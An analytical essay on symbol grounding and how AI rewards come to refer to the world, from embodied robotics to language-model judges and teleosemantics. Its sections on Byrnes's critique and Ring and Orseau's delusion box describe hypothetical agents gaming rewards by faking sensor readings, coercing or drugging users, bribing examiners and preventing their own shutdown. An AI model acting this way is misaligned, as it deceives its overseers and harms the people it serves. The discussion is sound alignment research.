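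No symbol for a can passed between these routines, so Harnad's problem had little to apply to. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot able to look at a can doesn't need a description of it. The design was also flexible, since anyone could put a can into the hand and the arm would retract as if Herbert had found it. But the hand would close just as readily on a paper cup. Whether that is an error depends on what the hand is for, and the same question came up with the lamp and the thermostat's sensor.

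The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou still held that thought uses symbols, but he argued that they are made from records of perception. According to *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), seeing a car activates the brain's visual areas, and other areas record part of the pattern. Later the brain can partly recreate that pattern with no car present. Records of many cars combine into what Barsalou calls a simulator. Thinking about cars consists of running this simulator, which can produce the look of a car from the front, the sound of its engine or the feel of sitting at the wheel.

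Abstract concepts are hard for this theory to explain. Barsalou's account of "true" matters for rewards because designers often want to reward true answers. Suppose someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud outside. They simulate the scene, look out of the window and compare what they see with the simulation. For Barsalou, the experience of finding a match is the basis of the concept of truth. If he is right, a reward model that receives only answers can represent what the world would be like if an answer were true, but it cannot observe the world to check for a match.

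Some experiments support Barsalou's account of human thinking. Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou reported in 2003 that people are faster to confirm that leaves rustle if they have just confirmed that a blender is loud than if they have just confirmed that cranberries are tart. Switching from taste to hearing seems to slow people down, as it would if they were using their senses to answer. This doesn't show that a system needs senses to refer to leaves, and models trained only on text do well on some tests of sensory concepts such as colour.

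### Robots that invent their own words

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, counts a symbol as grounded when the system has a method for deciding whether the associated concept applies to an object. A classifier that works on camera data is one such method. By this standard, robots had grounded symbols by the early 1970s, when a robot called Shakey could follow a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner.

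Steels thinks the critics of such robots had one good point, which is that Shakey's programmers had worked out what would count as "big" and as a "pyramid" and had written the links between word and object themselves. Letting a robot learn from labelled examples is better, but Steels thinks it does not go far enough, since people still choose the examples and supply the words. In both cases "the semantics are still coming from us humans". He argues that a robot must set up the links itself to solve the problem.

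Steels's evidence that robots can do this comes from language games. In the colour guessing game, two agents see the same set of colour samples. The speaker picks one and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others, creating a new category if necessary. It then says the word it associates with that category, or invents one if it has none. The hearer uses its own categories to guess which sample the speaker picked. After a wrong guess, the speaker indicates the right sample and the hearer adjusts its categories or its vocabulary. Both agents strengthen the links between words and categories that worked and weaken the ones that failed. After many games, a population that began with no colour words shares a working vocabulary. Steels treats the agents' rising success in the games as the objective test that the problem is solved.

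Other researchers thought this premature. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi says research is most needed on the step from words that point to things to words that take their meaning from other words. Agents that can name a colour they see, for example, are still far from learning what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

Reward models fail Steels's test because developers train them on people's comparisons. The robot gripper's classifier for red boxes also fails, because it learned from labelled recordings. But passing the test would not ensure that a system learned the categories designers want. Agents in the colour game may divide up the colours in any way that lets them win, so two separate populations could settle on different categories. A designer who rewards politeness wants the human category. The designer could join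 the game as a player. Steels describes someone who asks for the wine and is handed the vinegar, after which both parties refine their ideas of what wine looks like. But when one player is human, that player's corrections are still human labels, given one at a time.

The game also needs a rule for success, which the experimenters wrote, so the agents' freedom to form their own concepts depended on a reward that someone else had specified.

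### Something at stake

Enactivists, who understand the mind as an activity by which living things sustain themselves, see that rule as the real gap. Their usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism needs it, so no designer had to assign it a value of 1.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in *Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003) that a robot can have a complete loop from sensors to motors and back and still have no needs of its own. Di Paolo had earlier simulated light-seeking robots whose artificial neurons changed their connections only when their activity left a set range. When the left and right light sensors were swapped, the robots at first steered away from the lights. Over time, some began to approach the lights again as their connections changed until activity returned to the set range. But Di Paolo had created the link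 between seeking light and keeping neurons in range by selecting robots that did both, and a robot that stayed in the dark would have come to no harm.

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Man and Damasio object that the usual definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals, leaves open whose goals they are. As a remedy, they propose a machine whose overriding goal is to stay within the limits that allow it to keep working, so that its rewards would depend on its own condition. Because a hard metal robot registers little of what happens to its body, they suggest using soft materials full of sensors, which can stretch, tear and signal the damage.

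Keramati and Gutkin (2014) provide the mathematics in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability*. An animal's internal state H is a list of quantities, each with a set point that the body tries to maintain. Call the distance from the set points D(H). The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

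Suppose an animal regulates energy and water, each with a set point of 100, and D is its ordinary geometric distance from those set points (Keramati and Gutkin allow other exponents). With 60 units of energy and 70 of water, the animal is 40 short of one and 30 short of the other, so D = √(40² + 30²) = 50. A meal worth 40 units of energy removes the first shortfall and leaves D = 30, so the reward is 50 − 30 = 20. A second helping would raise energy to 140 and D back to 50, giving a reward of −20. The same food is good or bad depending on the animal's state, without a separate rule about overeating.

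An agent with this reward might seem to have a reason to starve itself for the pleasure of the next meal. The formula rules this out as long as later rewards count for less. Starting at the set point, drifting 20 units away and then returning earns −20 followed by +20. With γ = 0.9 the total is −20 + 0.9 × 20 = −2, which is worse than staying put. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. Writing D₀ for the starting distance and D₁, D₂ and so on for the later ones, the expected return from the first section rearranges into

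J = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so whatever earns the most reward also keeps the animal closest to its set points over time.

The formula alone does not satisfy an enactivist. A programmer can run it in a simulator on two numbers called "energy" and "water", and those names depend on the programmer as much as "temp" did in the thermostat's program. This changes when the quantity is real and the system stops working if that quantity strays too far. A robot whose motors stop at zero charge needs charge regardless of anyone's interpretation.

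### Rewards measured in the environment

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, proposed a less demanding kind of contact with the world in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect the next generation of AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions rather than from human text. Sutton has elsewhere described reward as "goals in terms of experience", and as one of the steps by which AI became more grounded. Silver now leads a London company built on the same idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's investors, Huang and Lin write that it is seeking a system that discovers all knowledge for itself, with no pre-training.

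Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded when it measures what an action brought about. They contrast this with what they call human prejudgement, where a person rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, an expert who reads some fitness advice and finds it sensible is prejudging it, while a fall in the user's resting heart rate three months later is a grounded signal. Silver and Sutton ask where the reward comes from and leave aside what it is about, so their grounding is not reference in the philosophers' sense.

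Silver and Sutton list dozens of signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy consumption and hunger. They accept that an agent maximising any one of these would not do whatever its user wanted. So they suggest that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of satisfaction would then be used to adjust the combination. They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the lower-level goal.

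In a made-up example, the network begins by giving one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A plan with 12,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 17, and a plan with 8,000 steps and eight hours scores 16, so the agent pushes the first. When the user reports being exhausted, the top level doubles the weight on sleep. The scores become 22 and 24, and the agent switches to the second plan. A few such reports can redirect a large amount of learning that needed no human labels.

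The proposal has an advantage over ratings of text. Bad advice can sound excellent, and a rater who only reads it may never find out that it left people less fit. Measuring the results might reveal this.

Byrnes answered in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of agents of this kind, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to steer them. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, a capable agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to raise the sleep figure, or force the user to exercise without end and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. For a user learning Spanish, it could bribe the examiner.

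These cases fall on opposite sides of the earlier distinction between the lamp and the heating bill. On the paint shaker, the step count no longer refers to anybody's steps, which is a failure of grounding. Under forced exercise, the count is accurate, but the reward leaves out everything else the user cares about. A better-grounded signal would help with the shaker but not with the forced exercise.

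Silver and Sutton rely on feedback to deal with both. Silver has said in an interview that a system told to make paperclips would notice people's distress and change course long before it paved over the world, though he added that he didn't want to claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the feedback is one more signal, which the agent can get by coercing or altering the people who give it. As for the two levels, he imagines a network that chooses among reward functions by setting a hundred weights. He argues that if every setting leads a powerful agent to behave badly, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

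Much of the argument depends on that "if". Byrnes supports it by example and offers to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, but he doesn't prove it. Developers ordinarily train an agent, see what it does wrong and change the reward. Byrnes grants that this works well now and will for a while, but he expects it to fail when agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. His reply is therefore stronger for the very capable agents that Silver and Sutton hope to build than for modest systems under close watch.

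### Acting on the sensor

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a more general version of the paint shaker, called a delusion box. An agent can put this device between the world and its own sensors and program it to show anything, including the maximum reward. An ideal planner that maximizes only reward will use the box, because no other behavior can earn more than the maximum reward at every step. Of the four kinds of agent that the paper compares, only the one that seeks new knowledge leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing from inputs it has chosen itself.

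These are idealised agents that plan perfectly. A trained system would first have to come across the box, or have a world model good enough to work out that one was possible. But the argument doesn't depend on what the sensors measure or how many there are. Adding signals makes the box harder to build, though the agent still has an incentive to build it.

Ring and Orseau's other main result is that once the reward-seeking agent has its delusion box, it only has to keep the arrangement going, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This matters for the enactivists' view because it means that self-preserving behavior doesn't show that a system's rewards are about the outside world.

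Real needs do offer some protection against delusion. Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal's brain estimates the value of food from its taste, because digestion is too slow for the brain to learn from. Taste can be fooled, and rats will work for saccharin, which is sweet but contains no energy. But a rat that ate nothing else would starve, so over many generations selection favours rats whose taste is a good guide to nourishment. A thermostat with a lamp under its sensor has no such correction, because the false reading does it no harm.

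However, the protection covers only the needs that keep the system alive. A household robot that depends on its battery has good reason to track its charge accurately, but this gives it no reason to care whether the kitchen is clean. Its owner could make the charger switch on only after the dishes are done. Something would then have to detect that the dishes are done, and the robot would have a vital interest in fooling it. The robot's need for charge is well grounded, but the problem of grounding the task remains.

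Man and Damasio recognize the difficulty of giving a machine interests of its own. They suggest that a feeling robot should have two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy, so that the suffering of others would also be bad for it. This would bring the robot's needs closer to ours if we knew how to build the empathy rule. That rule would have to serve the same function as human social instincts, and Byrnes's account of those instincts is still conjecture. A machine that values its own survival also has a reason to resist being switched off.

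### Whether senses are enough for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the basic premise of the embodied view. Their 2023 text discusses a thought experiment in which a clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can imitate either correspondent, without ever having encountered a coconut or a tree. To address the response that the octopus needs more than words, they introduce a "sensorigraph", which also supplies rich sensory signals. The octopus now has more patterns to learn, and the patterns in one kind of signal match those in another, but they argue that this alone would not make any of its internal states about coconuts.

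Two real systems illustrate the point. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquired the function of tracking anything beyond what matching requires. In a robot called SayCan, a language model broke spoken instructions into steps and a separate controller carried them out. The language model was not trained further on whether the steps succeeded, so in Coelho Mollo and Millière's view its words referred to exactly what they had referred to before it had a body.

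They also deny that a body is necessary. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned the term from others who learned it from others, yet they can think and talk about it. An enactivist could answer that these people have bodies and had plenty of direct contact with other things first. The example shows that a particular word can be grounded without direct contact, but leaves open whether a whole vocabulary could be.

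Newer robots have led Coelho Mollo and Millière to say more about what a body can contribute. Vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, train on images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. The same training process covers perception, action and success. At least some internal states persist because they help the robot bring about particular outcomes, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a plausible source of reference. They think the history of training is what matters, so a body helps when the training uses it.

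For a designer, this again makes the criterion for success in training important. If a program classifies a drawer as closed whenever the camera image looks right, training favours states that help produce the right image. Most of the time, these states track the drawer.

### Contact before language

The most recent defence of the idea that grounding begins before words is Cojocariu's. A cat hunting a mouse keeps track of its position, speed and direction, and the mouse matters to the cat. Cojocariu calls this connection basic grounding. He does not regard it as a representation, following the philosophers Hutto and Myin, who hold that minds without language are directed at the world but have no contents that could be true or false. A child already has such a connection to cats when she learns the word "cat". The word attaches to this connection, and she can then use it in sentences such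 as "cats are mammals". Once she can coordinate the two uses, the word refers to cats. Cojocariu argues that language models start by relating words to other words and never get past that stage, and that the stages cannot happen in reverse order.

Cojocariu holds that grounding depends on learning through one encounter after another, from one place in the world, with something at stake. Training on huge batches of recordings has none of these features, so adding a camera would not ground a model trained that way. An agent that learned from its own stream of experience, as Silver and Sutton propose, would come closer, and one with real needs would come closer still.

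Cojocariu applies the argument to human feedback. A rater who marks an answer as accurate draws on a lifetime of contact with the world. The model receives a number that makes similar text more or less likely, so on this view the grounding stays with the rater. A frog goes hungry if its detector fires at shadows, whereas a language model's detectors only have to satisfy a person who has needs like the frog's.

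His example is a group of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language changes with their lives, and "outside" soon means a place where people suffocate. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written by settlers. A frozen reward model would likewise keep scoring the suggestion as kind.

The example is less decisive than it seems. Much text from Earth describes the Martian atmosphere, and a current model whose prompt mentioned Mars would be unlikely to recommend a walk outside. The example therefore needs a change that nobody has yet described in writing. Even then, the advice is dangerous because "outside" refers to the ground beyond the airlock. If the word referred to nothing, the advice could not be wrong about that ground. Cojocariu could answer that the settlers supply the reference when they read the advice, just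 as, for Harnad, readers supply the meaning of a book.

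## The view that patterns of word use are enough

Cojocariu's settlers on Mars got bad advice because their language model had learned what "outside" means only from how people on Earth write about it. Defenders of text-trained models think the way people use a word reveals most of its meaning. Zellig Harris in 1954 and J. R. Firth in 1957 had already proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis.

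Distributional semantics turns the hypothesis into arithmetic by counting how often each word occurs near certain others. The counts in this small example are invented:

| | reply | thanked | shouted | boiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polite | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| courteous | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| rude | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| kettle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the rows are proportional and 0 if they share no contexts. "Polite" scores 0.99 with "courteous" and 0.02 with "kettle", so the counts alone are enough to pick out the near-synonym. But "polite" also scores 0.74 with "rude", because people use the two words in many of the same contexts. This is awkward for a designer who wants to reward one and penalise the other.

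Language models learn their vectors by prediction instead of counting. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a vector and predicts which token comes next. After each prediction, training adjusts the model to make the right token more likely. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors. A token's vector also changes with the surrounding text, so "cold" has a different vector in "a cold reply" than in "a cold kitchen".

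### From a sentence to a reward

How much a model can learn this way matters for reward specification because many rewards now start as sentences. A designer may write a principle, a set of instructions, or a rubric of weighted criteria, and a language model then acts as judge. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people supply a list of principles and a model compares outputs in place of human raters. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) uses language models for reward design because social and moral norms are ambiguous and depend on context, so an agent with an incomplete objective can easily violate them. Except for Wang and LaCroix, the writers in this debate discuss meaning rather than rewards, and this report applies their views to rewards.

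Suppose the principle is "choose the more polite reply" and the case is the student's email to the professor. A program inserts the principle, the student's question and the two replies, labelled A and B, into a template that ends with "The better reply is". The judge turns this text into tokens and the tokens into vectors. Each layer adjusts the vectors based on one another, so the request for politeness can affect how the judge processes the replies. From the last vector, the judge computes a score for every possible next token. If "A" gets 3.2 and "B" gets 1.2, the program ignores all other tokens and applies the sigmoid function to the difference, giving sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.88. This number can serve as the reward for reply A, or as a label for training a reward model.

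With a rubric, the judge answers several questions instead of one. The designer might give a weight of 2 to apologising for the delay, and 1 each to proposing a new deadline and not blaming the professor. If the judge's probabilities of "yes" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is (1.8 + 0.5 + 0.8)/4 ≈ 0.78.

The word "polite" affects these numbers only through what the judge has learned about its use. If somebody had exchanged "polite" and "rude" throughout the judge's training text and left the designer's instruction alone, the same program would reward insults. In a reward machine, a person writes or trains the labelling function that connects "coffee" to coffee. Here the connection has to come from the judge's training, and the dispute is about whether text can provide it. (How reliable such judges are in practice is a separate matter.)

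### The octopus and the postage stamp

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that text alone cannot provide natural language understanding. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Specifically, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that people can use e to convey. A model trained only on expressions has no evidence about which intentions they are paired with.

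Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islanders, A and B. Once it can predict how B answers A, it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail when A, chased by a bear and holding only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon.

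Bender and Koller tried a similar question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice about bears. This counts against Bender and Koller's expectation that a system trained on form will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, although current models have also trained on human judgements, which are more than form. But their point about reference still holds, since the octopus could give A advice that saves A's life without being able to recognise a bear.

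Another of Bender and Koller's tests gives a model unlimited English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. Someone then shows the model a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that the test seems unfair, but say that this is the point, because the training data don't show which words go with which things.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) replies that the octopus test assumes, without argument, that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", which has no discernible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. A stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay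 for and attach to a letter to get the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in such relations to other concepts, so a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered already has part of the concept.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal these relations because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produces. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single dimension over time. This shows that a limited record can contain a lot of information about a system, but it does not show that text is that kind of record.

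They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they concede that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like. How much this gap matters depends on the reward. Politeness in an email depends largely on how words relate to other words and to people's reactions, which people have written about at length. A household robot rewarded for a clean kitchen needs the kind of knowledge the octopus lacks, because it has to recognize what a clean kitchen looks like.

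Another reply is that models get reference second-hand, as people do when they learn the term "enriched uranium" from others. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that models trained on a community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. A judge's word "polite" would then refer to politeness even when the judge applied it badly, and a bad verdict would be a mistake about politeness. But the judge could still base its scores on length. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

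### Newman's objection

Conceptual role theory faces a difficulty that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things. Newman replied that this is hardly knowledge at all, because for any structure you like, any collection with enough members has some system of relations with that structure. As *Is Structure Not Enough* explains the charge, all we could discover by observation is how many things there are.

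Three letters are enough to show the problem. Suppose a text contains the sentences "Alpha is kinder than Beta", "Beta is kinder than Gamma" and "Alpha is kinder than Gamma". Here are two ways to interpret it:

| Expression | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | the courteous letter | the insulting letter |
| "Beta" | the plain letter | the courteous letter |
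| "Gamma" | the insulting letter | the plain letter |
| "is kinder than" | courteous to plain, plain to insulting, courteous to insulting | insulting to courteous, courteous to plain, insulting to plain |

All three sentences are true on both interpretations. Someone who had only the text could not choose between the interpretations, yet on the permuted interpretation a reward for kindness would go to the insulting letter. Adding sentences doesn't help, because we can reinterpret their words in the same way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this construction to argue that the truth of sentences cannot determine what their words refer to.

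The natural answer, which *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) considers, is that an acceptable interpretation must respect causal links between words and things. Insults, for example, don't cause people to call a letter kind. Putnam's side replies that this condition is just more theory, and that its words have permuted interpretations too. However, a causal link can constrain interpretation without anyone describing it. Accepting this answer still means accepting that something besides structure is needed.

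A small addition to the patterns of word use can be enough to fix what the names refer to. If a causal link ties "is kinder than" to the intended ordering, only one assignment of the three names makes all the sentences true. A symmetrical relation such as "differs in tone from" would still allow all six, as with the pickaxe, the lava and the door.

*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* argues that the charge of triviality depends on how one reads Russell. Knowing only that some relations with a given structure exist amounts to knowing how many things there are, but knowing the structure of the actual relations is far from trivial, though it leaves open which objects stand in them. A text-trained model could encode a great deal about that structure without identifying the objects.

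### Experiments on what text-trained models recover

Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* that experiments should decide how much grounding matters. If researchers find no measurable difference between the concepts of a text-trained model and those of a grounded model, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters.

Early results favoured the text-trained models. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 finding by Abdou and colleagues that such a model recovers the main geometry of colour. Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples linking words to real colours or directions, and the models extended the links to other words. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a linear formula that estimates the latitude and longitude of places from a text-trained model's internal states. These last two experiments needed some correct pairs to start from, so they show that a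 short key is enough, as it was for Armstrong's encyclopaedia, but leave open whether a model could do without one.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors, without using any matched pairs of vectors. Their method received one model's vectors for a million short passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. It learned to map both sets into a shared space and out again, so that translated vectors looked like real ones, translating a vector there and back returned the original, and distances between passages stayed roughly the same. They then checked, in batches of 8,192 new passages, whether each translated vector was closest to the second model's vector for the same passage. It was 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. On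 patient records, which differ from the training passages, the figure fell to 1% for one pair.

Bender and Koller accepted that accurate translation between languages, learned without paired examples, would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation doesn't require meaning. They could likewise answer that the 2025 result doesn't require meaning, since both sides of the experiment consist of text. The result shows that different text models arrive at similar structures, but Newman's objection applies to a shared structure too.

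Matching words with pictures is a better test. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, took ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and computed an average image vector and an average text vector for each. Of the 3,628,800 ways to pair the images with the words, they chose the one in which the distances among images best matched the distances among words. Guessing gets 10% of the pairs right on average. With DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, the method got 80% right on one dataset and 100% on another. The experiment resembles Bender and Koller's test with unlinked photographs, though Schnaus and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it shows that text and pictures contain more information about each other than that test suggests.

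The method still relied on people, who had already sorted the pictures into classes. When a program formed the groups instead, at most 51% of the pictures got the right name. Accuracy also fell when the classes were more numerous and finer. Schnaus and colleagues add that symmetries can make several pairings equally good, which is a small-scale version of Newman's problem.

Researchers have continued to debate through 2026 how far such matching extends. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that large models converge on one representation of the world whether they learn from text or images. The main evidence came from taking a captioned picture, finding the picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and the caption's ten nearest in a language model, and measuring how much the two sets overlap. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues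 (2026) found an overlap of 13.5% with 1,024 items to choose from and 0.8% with 15 million. In a large collection, an image model matches a car with cars in the same pose, whereas a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share only coarse categories.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that more capable language models still agree better with image models, provided the captions are clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that the quirks of a single caption lower the measured agreement. But agreement between text and image models stays well below agreement between two models of the same kind. Rewards often depend on finer detail than coarse categories such as "kitchen" and "car park" capture. A cleaning robot's reward,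 for example, has to distinguish a wiped worktop from a greasy one.

Researchers have also asked models questions that psychologists ask people about words, such as how strongly they experience a thing by touch. Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with people's for about 4,400 words. The two agreed most on properties unrelated to the senses, less on sensory properties, and least on properties related to movement. Models also trained on images did better on visual properties. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) welcomes the study as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses.

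The gap may be partly due to the models' training data. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training the models further on some of the human ratings. However, agreement on ratings is weak evidence of reference, since a person blind from birth can learn that others rate "scarlet" as highly visual. Harnad still holds that language models lack sensorimotor grounding altogether. In *Language writ large*, he suggests that constraints in language itself, at very large scale, may explain some of the models' coherence.

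Whether a model can predict what people want matters more to reward designers. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in such things as income and longevity, and asked each to choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by choosing what the majority prefers. If 70% of people prefer the same life in every pair, a model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Such a model could be a useful judge of written outcomes, whatever its words refer to.

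### Armstrong's forecast

If text leaves models ungrounded, this might limit what they can do. Armstrong predicted such a limit in 2020, when GPT-3 was new. He argued that a simple model of how people write is enough to imitate human text, and that small steps from it towards a full model of people, built up from physics, would bring little improvement. He therefore expected GPT-3's successors to level off at or near the best human ability. As a test, he suggested training one on all physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it produced the theory of relativity.

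Armstrong expected models to keep to the simpler account of human writing unless something pushed them further, and he listed reinforcement learning among the things that could. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, often with rewards from programs that check answers. The abilities of current models therefore don't test his argument about models that only predict text.

Success in mathematics would not settle what a model's symbols refer to, because structure is nearly all that matters in mathematics, as it is with checkmate. A theorem about one collection of objects holds for every other collection with the same structure, so nobody needs to know which collection the symbols refer to.

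Success at forecasting would not settle reference either, even though forecasts concern events in the world, because scoring a forecast means checking whether a sentence came true. The permuted interpretation of the three letters kept every sentence true, and a forecast that comes true on the ordinary interpretation likewise comes true on a permuted one. No score can therefore show which of the two interpretations the system's internal states fit.

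### Whether alignment requires language

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, makes a stronger claim for language, which is that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. Value alignment here means getting an AI system's objectives to match people's. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, an earlier draft, sets out the main argument in numbered steps, which amount to this:

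1. Value alignment has the same structure as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).
2. Such problems arise mainly because one party has information that the other lacks.
3. Solving them therefore requires a way to pass on information, and more complex cases require a richer one.
4. Language is uniquely rich, because it can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of messages.
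5. So sufficiently complex value alignment requires language.

LaCroix illustrates the importance of information with a game in which the principal picks a number and both players win if the agent guesses it. Their interests are identical, but the agent will probably guess wrong unless the principal sends a message.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because language may be the richest channel without being the only one that is rich enough. The robot gripper in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* learned new tasks from labelled recordings and a reward machine written in a formal language. LaCroix's draft uses "natural language" as shorthand for certain features, above all the ability to combine words, so a reward machine might count as natural language in that sense. But then the claim would no longer be about language in the everyday sense.

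The claim that missing information is the main cause relies on a result from economics. With full information, a principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal wants, even if their interests conflict. The result assumes that the principal controls rewards and penalties that the agent cannot evade, but a capable AI system might tamper with them. LaCroix acknowledges that the result holds within an economic model and may not carry over to real cases.

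LaCroix also argues that designers still write objectives by hand, which makes them as brittle as the hand-written rules of early AI. Learned reward models and rubrics in plain English weaken that comparison. LaCroix's more modest conclusion, that language is highly valuable for alignment, still holds despite the objections, because asking people what they prefer is much quicker than working it out from their behaviour.

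Language models don't meet LaCroix's condition, partly for the reasons Bender and Koller give, and LaCroix calls the models' output literally meaningless. But LaCroix grants that some alignment problems may require only a functional understanding of language. Researchers can test for functional understanding by changing the cases and seeing whether a judge still applies "polite" as the designer would.

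Even in a fluent conversation, the speakers convey the right information only if their words already refer to the same things, as in the owner's conversation with the household robot about the oven.

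## The view that training itself can ground a reward model's states

If a conversation about ovens works only when the robot's word "oven" already refers to ovens, something must have connected the word to ovens beforehand. Some philosophers think training can do this. They draw on teleosemantics, a group of theories that explain what a state inside an animal or machine is about by what the state is for. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the approach began in the mid-1980s with work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau. Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have since developed their own versions.

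### Functions and the frog

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. The most widely held account explains this difference by history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, whereas the noise did not. A heart that stops pumping is therefore failing to perform its function, regardless of what anyone thinks.

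Teleosemantics applies the same reasoning to information. A state represents a thing if its function is to carry information about that thing, meaning that such states persisted because they carried the information and the animal used it. If the state occurs without the thing, the animal misrepresents its surroundings. Shea and others allow learning as well as evolution to confer functions, and without that extension the theory would be of little use for trained networks.

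The usual example is a frog whose tongue shoots out when a fly crosses its view and certain cells in its retina fire. Frogs whose cells fired reliably at flies ate better and left more descendants than frogs whose cells fired at shadows. The firing therefore represents a fly, and a frog that snaps at an airgun pellet has made a mistake. It counts as a mistake because of the frog's ancestry, so nobody has to interpret the cells.

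Philosophers disagree about what the firing represents. A fly in the frog's pond is also food and a small, dark, moving thing. Millikan distinguishes the mechanism that produces a signal from the one that consumes it, and holds that the consumer's needs determine what the signal represents. Papineau illustrates the idea in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means "leopard" because running up a tree is the right response to a leopard. The frog's tongue and stomach need food, so on Millikan's view the firing represents food. Neander looks at the producer instead. The cells respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her view the firing represents those. A cell that fires at a pellet is therefore working as it should, even if the frog then swallows something it can't digest.

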